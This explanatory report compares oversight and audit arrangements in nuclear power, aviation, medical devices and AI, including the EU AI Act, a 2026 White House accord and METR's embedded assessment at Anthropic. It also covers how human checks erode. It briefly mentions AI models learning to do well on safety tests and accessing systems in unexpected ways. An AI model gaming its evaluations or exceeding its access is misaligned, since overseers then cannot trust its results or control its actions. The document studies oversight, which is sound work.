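Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether the overseer catches them. Airports already test security staff this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. However, employers could use the results to monitor staff for other purposes, and overseers may become good at spotting planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

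A strong claim also requires many planted errors. If an employer plants 29 errors and the overseer catches them all, the employer can be 95% confident that she misses fewer than 1 in 10 errors of that kind. To be equally confident that she misses fewer than 1 in 100, the employer would have to plant 299, and she would have to catch them all.

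## Audit: records, independent checkers and investigation

An employer who plants errors to test a reviewer also chooses the errors, sees the results first and decides what to do if they are bad. If the reviewer misses half the errors, admitting it may mean hiring more people or withdrawing a product. Approvers and overseers don't solve this problem, since they usually work for the organisation whose machine they control. An audit is done by someone with less to lose from a bad result.

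### Four activities called audit

People use the word "audit" for four activities that can reveal different things. Suppose each of a hospital's insulin pumps relies on a single glucose sensor, and one night a faulty sensor causes a pump to give a patient an overdose.

The pump's records can show that it delivered six units at 2:04 and that nobody acknowledged the alarm. Records are only the raw material of an audit until somebody examines them. They can't stop a dose, and they contain only what somebody arranged to store. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and refitted it without its four bolts. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, which would have triggered an inspection, but nobody made the record, so the panel wasn't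 inspected.

A compliance audit checks whether people followed the written procedures. At the hospital, it might show that the safety officer skipped two monthly reviews of the pump records. But the staff could follow every procedure and patients would still be at risk, because the procedures allow a pump to rely on one sensor.

In an independent safety assessment, an assessor decides whether the system is safe enough, regardless of what the procedures require. She could object to the single sensor before it harms anyone. But her conclusion depends on her judgement, and the hospital may be free to ignore it.

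Accident investigators work backwards from the harm. They can compare the sensor's reading with a blood sample, take the pump apart and find causes that nobody had thought to put on a checklist. Their work comes too late for the patient who was harmed, and it protects other patients only if somebody acts on the findings. The warning that followed the incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, for example, never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

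An examiner's report doesn't stop an AI system by itself. Its effect depends largely on who pays the examiner, what she may see, whether she may publish, and who can stop the system if she finds a problem.

### Quality assurance in nuclear plants

American nuclear plants employ many of their own checkers. Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations sets 18 quality assurance criteria that companies must apply to activities affecting safety-related equipment, according to the NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*.

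Criterion I requires that checkers have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that others have carried them out. They must also report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations. If an inspector who rejects a weld reported to the construction manager, every rejection would add delay and expense to her own boss's project. The company still pays her, so Criterion I doesn't remove that conflict from the company, but it moves the conflict up to someone who also answers for safety.

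Criterion XVIII requires planned, periodic audits to establish whether staff comply with the quality programme and whether the programme is effective. Trained people with no direct responsibility for the area examine it using written procedures or checklists. The area's managers review the results, and auditors return to deficient areas where necessary. A checklist is probably better for checking compliance than effectiveness, because its writer has to know in advance what to look for.

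The power to stop work is clearer in a nuclear quality standard reproduced by EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy. Under the standard, quality staff should ensure that further installation or use of a defective item is controlled until the defect is properly resolved. An inspector can therefore hold back a cracked pump without first settling a dispute over the budget.

These arrangements failed at several construction sites around 1980. At the Zimmer plant in Ohio, the NRC halted safety-related construction in 1982 over quality problems, and the owners later converted the almost finished plant to burn coal. An NRC study of such failures found that they resulted from poor management control, partly because some project teams had never built a nuclear plant. It also found that the NRC had not screened applicants well enough. The study recommended comprehensive third-party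 audits and warned companies against using quality assurance as a substitute for management.

### Flight recorders and accident investigators

Airliners carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder in housings built to survive a crash. The airline pays for both, but it can't decide after an accident which parts of the recordings investigators get, although it can still lose evidence. The voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines flight kept only the latest two hours, and it recorded over the blowout because nobody cut its power in time. Congress voted that year to require voice recorders that keep 25 hours.

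Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. The FAA belongs to that department, and investigators may have to conclude that the FAA approved a bad design. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. American law also keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses and companies somewhat less reason to withhold information.

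Taxpayers fund the Board, which can subpoena evidence and decides what goes into its own report. It may disclose trade secrets when necessary to protect health and safety, after notifying those affected. But it cannot ground an aircraft or order a design change. It makes recommendations, which the Department of Transportation must answer within 90 days but may refuse to carry out.

The Board's lack of power to order design changes is sometimes a serious weakness. There is a reasonable argument for leaving that decision to the FAA, however. If the Board ordered design changes, it would later have to investigate accidents that its own changes had caused or failed to prevent.

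The Board is independent, but its investigators rely on staff from the manufacturer and the airline to help them understand the aircraft. These staff help collect facts but take no part in the Board's analysis. Without them, the investigation would probably be worse, even though it would look more independent.

### Inspections and incident reports for medical devices

Medical device makers audit their own quality systems, using auditors who did not do the work under review, and the FDA also inspects the companies. For decades, the FDA's rules generally kept internal audit reports out of those inspections, on the theory that employees would write more honestly if the regulator did not read them. The FDA dropped this exception when its new quality regulation took effect in February 2026. Inspectors can now use the reports to see whether a company knew of a problem. Employees may write blander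 reports as a result, but it is too early to tell how much blander.

The FDA relies on reports to learn about problems with devices after they are sold. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act urgently to prevent substantial harm. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

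Such a reporting system can reveal a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses, which no premarket study would find. But somebody has to suspect the device first. If an insulin pump gives an overdose to a frail patient who was already expected to die, the nurse may see nothing to report. The reports also don't give a failure rate. If hospitals report 200 overdoses from one pump and 50 from another, the first may have ten times as many users.

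Medical devices have no equivalent of the NTSB. The manufacturer normally investigates incidents involving its own product, and the FDA, which allowed that product onto the market, reviews the explanation. The FDA can inspect the factory and, in serious cases, order a recall. This gives it much more power than an accident investigator, but it is less independent when the mistake was its own earlier decision.

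Incident reports can also go unpublished without the public noticing. In 2019 Kaiser Health News reported that manufacturers had filed at least 1.1 million incident reports with the FDA since 2016 through a special route that kept them out of its public database. Surgeons choosing a stapler could not consult these reports. The FDA then ended the programme and released the old reports.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

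The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. About 1,500 Boeing engineers in the programme examined designs and made official findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid and managed them, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

There are practical reasons to delegate. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than almost anyone in government could. An expert with a conflict of interest may well examine a routine seat bracket better than an outsider who has never designed one.

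Boeing made MCAS, the software that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down, much more powerful at low speeds after the early safety work. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing did not give the FAA any certification documents detailing the change. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. Meanwhile, the FAA had delegated more of the certification work to Boeing, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate.

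The FAA therefore depended on Boeing both for the judgement and for the information it would have needed to question that judgement. A House committee reported that in a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had perceived undue pressure.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it, and they may contact the agency directly. A supervisor who interferes with their work faces a penalty. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, a description that closely fits MCAS. The FAA must also check assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates findings on a critical design feature.

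These changes address access and the assumptions that failed, but Boeing still pays the engineers. An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Some opportunities remained, particularly in decisions about pay and whom to furlough first.

### The technical authority after Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia and struck the shuttle's left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, although NASA's specifications did not allow debris to hit the shuttle. Managers gradually came to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem. When a large piece came off in October 2002, they did not class it as an in-flight anomaly, a classification that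 would have required more attention before the next launch.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff relied on funding from the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. It called for an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for the programme's schedule or cost. Only this authority would be able to waive a technical requirement. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch.

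The Board wanted the examiner to have the right to grant or refuse waivers, which is an approval right and goes much further than an audit. The examiner would not have to persuade the programme's managers to take a finding seriously. With such an authority, the people hoping to launch on time could not have decided that the foam loss in October was normal. However, an authority that grants waivers becomes partly responsible for the result and needs someone else to examine its decisions.

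NASA created a version of this authority, which was tested in June 2006. The chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded that the shuttle Discovery should not fly until engineers had redesigned some of the tank's foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two officials did not appeal, because a crew with a damaged shuttle could shelter on the International Space Station. Discovery flew and returned safely, though that doesn't show who was right about the risk. The arrangement forced the most senior person to make the decision openly, with the objections on record. Before Columbia was lost, engineers who wanted photographs of its damaged wing could not get their request properly considered.

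### Logs and self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers records reasonably well. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, and who verified the result. The stadium's log must therefore identify the two guards who confirmed a match. The article does not expressly require a hiring system's log to show who changed a ranking, so an auditor may be unable to tell whether the human overseer ever disagreed with the system's rankings.

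Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Suppose a company's AI system rejects a woman's application in January, and in September she learns that it may have marked down applicants over fifty. The company may lawfully have deleted the log by then. Six months is short for a harm that people can often detect only in statistics, although data protection law gives companies a reason not to keep personal data for ever.

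Most high-risk systems do not need an outside examination before sale. Under Article 43, the provider for most listed uses assesses its own quality system and technical documentation, then declares that the product conforms. An outside body may have to examine biometric systems, chiefly when the provider has not fully applied recognised standards. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for that product, which for many medical devices involves an outside body paid by the manufacturer.

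EU lawmakers limited outside assessment at first because, as a recital explains, professional certifiers still had little experience with AI. That is a fair reason, since a bad certificate can do more harm than none. But self-assessment gives the state less control than the FAA had over Boeing. Boeing's designated engineers acted for the regulator, which could take a finding back, whereas a company assessing its own hiring software acts for itself and does not have to show any authority the file before the product goes on sale.

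Later, the authorities can demand documents and, under stricter conditions, source code, and they can have a dangerous system withdrawn. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days in most cases and within ten if someone has died. It must also investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This last rule protects evidence, much as a crash-proof recorder does. Without it, an engineer trying to fix a model could easily overwrite the version that caused the harm.

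### The White House Accord

In the United States, the largest AI companies have promised outside audits, although no law requires them. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

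The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

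The order of the dates is slightly odd, because an auditor hired in December may have no minimum standard to check until the end of January. The standards are internal, so an auditor who checks only compliance could truthfully report that a company complies even if its rules are weak. Monitoring "model safety" suggests a broader assessment, but the published dates don't specify its scope.

Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments gives them the right to publish or to stop a model. The commitments are promises, so a company that misses a date does not break the law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding".

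A company can pay for its own audit without ruining it. Listed companies pay their financial auditors too, but American law makes a committee of the board responsible for hiring them, and a separate body inspects the auditors' work. The Accord's board committees could eventually take on the hiring role, but the Accord has nothing yet like the separate inspection body.

### METR at Anthropic

One outside examination has already gone much further than the Accord's deadlines require. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, began receiving "employee-like access" to Anthropic in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

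METR had already examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research could leave the company less time to find problems in one model before it builds the next. The assessment lasted eleven weeks and took up the time of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees, who held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

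METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was based on a benchmark figure of 1.9 times, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table describing the omitted evidence as far as it could. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is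 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a serious concern in a report about the dangers of moving fast, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which consideration decided a particular deletion. At the NTSB, the Board rather than the manufacturer resolves the same conflict between secrecy and safety. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable in AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it expressly noted.

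Anthropic also influenced the scope. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR could disclose that the check was dropped but could not complete it. An Appendix B auditor who was denied access to records would report that as a finding.

METR's independence is disputed. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant amount of free model access. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Free access is hard to reconcile with the second condition, because METR would have trouble doing its research without it. One member of the assessment team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed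 this and had a colleague review that person's work.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR's staff have social ties to AI companies and share a research centre with some of the companies' employees, the team is small, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted. The last point is correct, and it makes Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors too generous, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

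The record gives less support to the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a weak staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

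These findings may have had some effect. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based mainly on what it expected from future models. But Anthropic had already told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently, so it's not clear that METR's assessment prompted the statement.

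### What an AI auditor could check against

AI auditors often have no equivalent of the specification that a nuclear inspector checks a weld against. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI safety. Companies do not yet make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A model may also have learned in training to do well on the tests.

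If she is right, compliance audits can for now establish that a company keeps logs and restricts access, but experts still have to judge whether its models are safe. The right of evaluators to publish their reasoning is then more important, because readers have no agreed standard for checking their conclusions.

A proposal from early 2026 would at least let readers see how thorough an audit was. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The first level is meant as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The upper levels need methods that auditors do not yet have. METR's work at Anthropic would probably fall in the lower half, since it was time-limited and relied heavily on data from the company.

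Grades could stop a company from presenting a two-week review as equal to a year of continuous access. An insurer might demand level 2 before covering a hospital that uses a model. But a high grade would only describe the strength of the evidence, and a thorough audit could still conclude that a system is dangerous. Somebody would then need the power to act on that finding, and in the voluntary arrangements the company holds that power.

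| Examiner | Who pays | Access | Who may publish | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear quality staff | Plant's owner | Activities affecting safety-related equipment | Mainly internal reports; NRC can inspect them | Quality staff can hold a defective item; NRC can stop the plant |
| NTSB | Taxpayers | Recorders, wreckage, subpoenaed evidence | The Board | FAA |
| FDA device inspectors | Taxpayers and industry fees | Factory and quality records, now including internal audits | FDA, with trade secrets removed | FDA, including by ordering a recall |
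| Boeing's designated engineers | Boeing | Design data | Boeing and the FAA | FAA, by withholding or withdrawing approval |
| Provider's self-assessment under the EU AI Act | Provider | Everything the provider has | Provider, which must publish little of it | Provider; authorities after sale |
| Auditors under the Accord | The AI company | Not specified in the dated commitments | Not specified | The AI company |
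| METR at Anthropic | Donors, with free model access from AI companies | Extensive but not unrestricted | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions | Anthropic |

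## Whether the roles hold under workload, money and hierarchy

A pharmacist who rejects a drug order may lose ten minutes and annoy a senior doctor. An official who orders a reactor to shut down may cost its owner millions of dollars. Both have written authority to do so, but workload, deadlines, cost and hierarchy give them reasons not to. Usually, people find that the work goes faster if they skip a check and that nothing bad happens when they do. They are seldom ordered to break a rule.

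### How work drifts towards the limit

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as having three limits, beyond which the company goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable, or accidents happen. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid exhaustion. Both pressures tend to move work towards the limit where accidents happen. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and they are likely to keep the ones that save money or effort.

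Adding layers of protection can hide this drift. If three checks guard against the same mistake, someone who skips one sees no effect because the other two still work. The risk of an accident then depends on whether colleagues elsewhere have skipped theirs.

One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The sailor who should have closed the doors was asleep. The company's standing orders let the captain assume that the ship was ready unless somebody reported a problem. Managers had turned down requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. Rasmussen also traces the accident to time pressure, excess passengers and the design of the berths. Different people made these decisions, and none of them could see the whole situation.

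Rasmussen's account is persuasive, but it draws heavily on accident reports, and drift is easy to find once you know an accident followed. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the behaviour he described. That shows his theory is consistent, but it can't show that the theory is true, because the simulation was built from it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why people inside an organisation may not notice the drift. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts, after hot gas escaped through the seals of a booster rocket. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. Each time, they analysed the damage and decided that enough safety margin remained, and they came to expect such damage. Vaughan called this the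 normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers followed NASA's procedures for accepting risk and did not knowingly endanger the crew, but their idea of an acceptable risk gradually changed.

Experience can mislead people about rare accidents. If landing after a badly flown approach caused an accident once in 10,000 times, a pilot who did it ten times a year for 30 years would have about a 97% chance of never having an accident, so her own career would give her little reason to stop. But an airline whose crews did it 10,000 times a year would average one accident a year.

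### Landings that pilots should have abandoned

Airlines set criteria that an aircraft must meet by a certain height, often 1,000 feet, such as the right speed, flight path and rate of descent. If the aircraft doesn't meet them, the approach is "unstable", and most airlines require the pilots to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Going around takes time and fuel, and passengers may miss their connections.

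Pilots rarely go around when an approach is unstable. According to Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, about 4% of approaches are unstable and crews go around in only about 3% of those. Pilots' compliance with resolution advisories is also disappointing, but much higher.

To find out why, the consultancy Presage surveyed 2,340 pilots. It randomly assigned those who had recently experienced both outcomes to recall either a go-around or an unstable approach that ended in a landing. This made it less likely that differences in the answers came from different kinds of pilots:

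| Pilots' answers | Recalling a go-around | Recalling an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| Considered the situation risky or unmanageable (scale of 1 to 6) | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Thought afterwards that they had made the wrong decision (1 to 6) | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Influence of company pressure to land (1 to 4) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Influence of peer or professional pressure (1 to 4) | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Company reprimands pilots for unstable approaches | 50% | 45% |
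| Company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |

Few pilots felt that their company had pushed them to land. Most of those who landed had thought they could manage the situation, and many later regretted landing. Colleagues seem to influence the decision a lot. Of the surveyed pilots who described a go-around, 56% remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who described a landing.

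Most of the airline managers who could have seen the pattern weren't looking for it. Of the 128 whose answers Presage analysed, 91% worked for companies that analysed flight data. But those who estimated the industry's compliance rate gave an average of 20%, and those who estimated their own airline's rate gave an average of 34%.

The survey has weaknesses. The events were about three years old on average, and pilots may have remembered an approach as safer because they landed without trouble. Few managers responded. Blajev and Curtis also could not sort the approaches by how dangerous they were. Continuing a slightly fast approach to a long, dry runway may well be safer than going around, since crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome. So perfect compliance with the present rules is not obviously the right goal, and pilots consider the criteria unrealistic.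 But a rule that nearly everyone breaks no longer helps pilots recognise the approaches they should abandon.

A couple of airlines told the project, off the record, that their compliance was close to 100%. If that is true, a 3% rate isn't inevitable. Blajev and Curtis recommend criteria that pilots find credible, a compliance target for each airline, and a non-punitive follow-up of every unstable landing. They think automatic alerts could be the most effective single measure, partly because a junior pilot would no longer have to tell the captain that the approach is unstable.

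### Drug alerts and barcodes

Doctors often overrule software. When a doctor orders a drug that may be unsafe for the patient, hospital software typically shows a warning, which she can dismiss with a click or two. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts.

Many of those overrides were justified. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians had overridden 53% of about 157,000 alerts in outpatient care. Reviewers checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and judged about half appropriate. In intensive care, Wong and colleagues (2018) judged 82% of about 2,400 overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

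In the outpatient study, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients with weak kidneys. Reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. Allergy records are full of old stomach upsets that aren't allergies, so doctors have good reason to ignore many of those warnings. The study's most worrying result is that they seem to have dismissed the kidney warnings just as readily, although those were usually right. The reviewers had more time than a doctor with a waiting room full of patients, but time pressure is also a likely explanation for the doctors' mistakes.

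Nurses also find ways around slow checks. In many hospitals, nurses have to scan the barcodes on the patient's wristband and on the drug so that a computer can confirm that they match. Koppel and colleagues (2008) watched and interviewed staff at five hospitals and found 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses scanned copies of patients' barcodes stuck to doorframes or carried on their belts. The computer then recorded a match even if the nurse was about to give the drug to the wrong patient.

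Working around a barcode check so that the log shows it was done is worse than openly skipping it, because an auditor who reads the log will find nothing wrong. Koppel and colleagues traced the workarounds to 31 causes, including torn wristbands, flat batteries, poor wireless connections and drugs without barcodes. New batteries might therefore improve compliance more than another training course. The study did not measure how many patients the workarounds harmed, and barcode checks can still be worth having. At a Boston hospital, Poon and colleagues (2010) found 41% fewer non-timing errors in giving drugs on units that used barcode checks.

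### Refusing a claim in 1.2 seconds

Sometimes the employer sets up the job so that reviewers sign off on decisions without checking them. Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna handled this review for certain tests and procedures, most of which cost a few hundred dollars. An algorithm flagged claims in which the test did not match an approved diagnosis, and Cigna's doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

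Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours in total on all 300,000 claims. At three minutes each, the reviews would have taken 15,000 hours, or about 47 doctors working full time for those two months. The doctor who developed the system said manual review would have required many more medical directors and the system had saved billions of dollars. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases each had handled.

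Their mistakes were unlikely to be challenged. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal such refusals. That is high by industry standards, since customers appealed about 0.2% of 49 million refusals in 2021, according to federal data cited by PBS News Hour.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. When two members sued, Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist.

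The records don't show how many of the refusals were wrong, and the algorithm may have been right about most of them. But no doctor can check a medical decision in 1.2 seconds, so the signature only made it look as if a doctor had reviewed the case. Cases that needed more thought also had time targets. An article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, describes dashboards that allowed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. A former Cigna doctor recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do a good job in that time.

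### The postponed inspection at Davis-Besse

A regulator can feel pressure from the costs its decisions impose on a company. In 2001 the operator of a South Carolina nuclear plant found dangerous cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would escape through the hole. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse in Ohio, wanted to wait until it stopped the reactor for refuelling at the end of March 2002, because an earlier shutdown would be expensive. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but agreed to let it run until 16 February.

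During the inspection, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. At that spot, only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the cooling water.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the agreement, and that staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before they would order a shutdown. The NRC's chairman rejected these conclusions and said that the staff had put safety first. The acid had been corroding the metal for years, so the six extra weeks did not cause the hole. The staff also did not know about the hole, and courts later convicted two people who had worked at the plant over misleading information given to the NRC. The repairs kept the plant closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy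 far more than an early inspection would have.

The demand for proof of danger also arose before the Challenger launch. The previous evening, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's own managers then overruled them. One of the engineers later testified that they had been asked to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas they normally had to prove it was safe. The default had changed from stopping to continuing without anyone changing a written rule. An official with full authority to stop a dangerous operation can still end up almost never using it if she has to prove the danger first.

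### Objecting to a superior

Hierarchy can keep people quiet even when they have noticed a mistake. In 1994 the NTSB reviewed 37 major accidents involving errors by US airline crews. In 31 of them, a crew member failed to notice or challenge a colleague's mistake. The captain was flying in about 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. Captains may take more of the difficult flights, but a likely reason is that correcting a first officer is easier than correcting a captain.

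Two experiments with nurses suggest what can help people refuse a dangerous order. In 1966 Hofling and colleagues had a stranger posing as a doctor telephone nurses and order twice the maximum dose printed on a medicine's label. Of 22 nurses, 21 were ready to give it before a researcher stopped them. When Rank and Jacobson tried a similar order in 1977, they used a familiar drug and let the nurses talk to colleagues, and only two of 18 were ready to go ahead. The experiments differed in several ways, so they don't show which change mattered most. Knowing the drug and being able to ask a colleague are both plausible reasons, and the pilots' survey also suggests that what a colleague says makes a difference.

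### Measures that keep a role in use

Monitoring whether people use a role can be very effective if they see the results. Armellino and colleagues (2012) used cameras in an American intensive care unit to check whether staff cleaned their hands when they entered or left a patient's room. During 16 weeks without feedback, staff did so 6.5% of the time. The hospital then began showing them their results in near real time, and the rate rose to 82% over the next 16 weeks and stayed high for more than a year. This was one unit without a control group, but it is hard to think of another explanation for such a large and lasting change. Hand-washing resembles a go-around in that the effort is immediate and the benefit usually invisible. However, a hospital that measured only barcode scans would have rewarded the nurse with the barcode on the doorframe, so the measurement has to be hard to fake.

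Strong evidence also supports changing who pays the checker. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

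Evidence on whether limiting working hours reduces errors is mixed. US rules generally limit reactor operators to 16 hours of work in any 24 and 72 in any week, and airline pilots also have limits. In a 2004 trial, Landrigan and colleagues found that junior doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more than on a schedule without them. But in 2020 they published a larger trial in children's intensive care units, which found more errors when hospitals eliminated the long shifts. Each doctor had more patients on the shorter schedule, and the disadvantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. Limiting hours without adding enough staff may therefore reduce fatigue but overload the people on duty.

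Confidential reporting brings out more information. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 incident reports a year when reporting could get them punished. After Denmark made reporting confidential and free of penalties in 2001, they filed about 980 in the first year. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA and usually avoid an FAA penalty if the violation was accidental. Reports like these reveal where people are skipping checks, but it is much harder to show that the reporting systems prevent accidents, because many other things affect the accident rate.

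The NRC also stations its own inspectors at each nuclear plant and moves them after several years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. These resident inspectors see things that a visiting inspector would miss, but those at Davis-Besse learned about boric acid on the reactor lid in 2000 and did not recognise how serious it was. The best evidence for inspections comes from randomly assigned ones in California. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) found that workplaces the state had chosen at random for a safety inspection had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards than similar workplaces it had not inspected.

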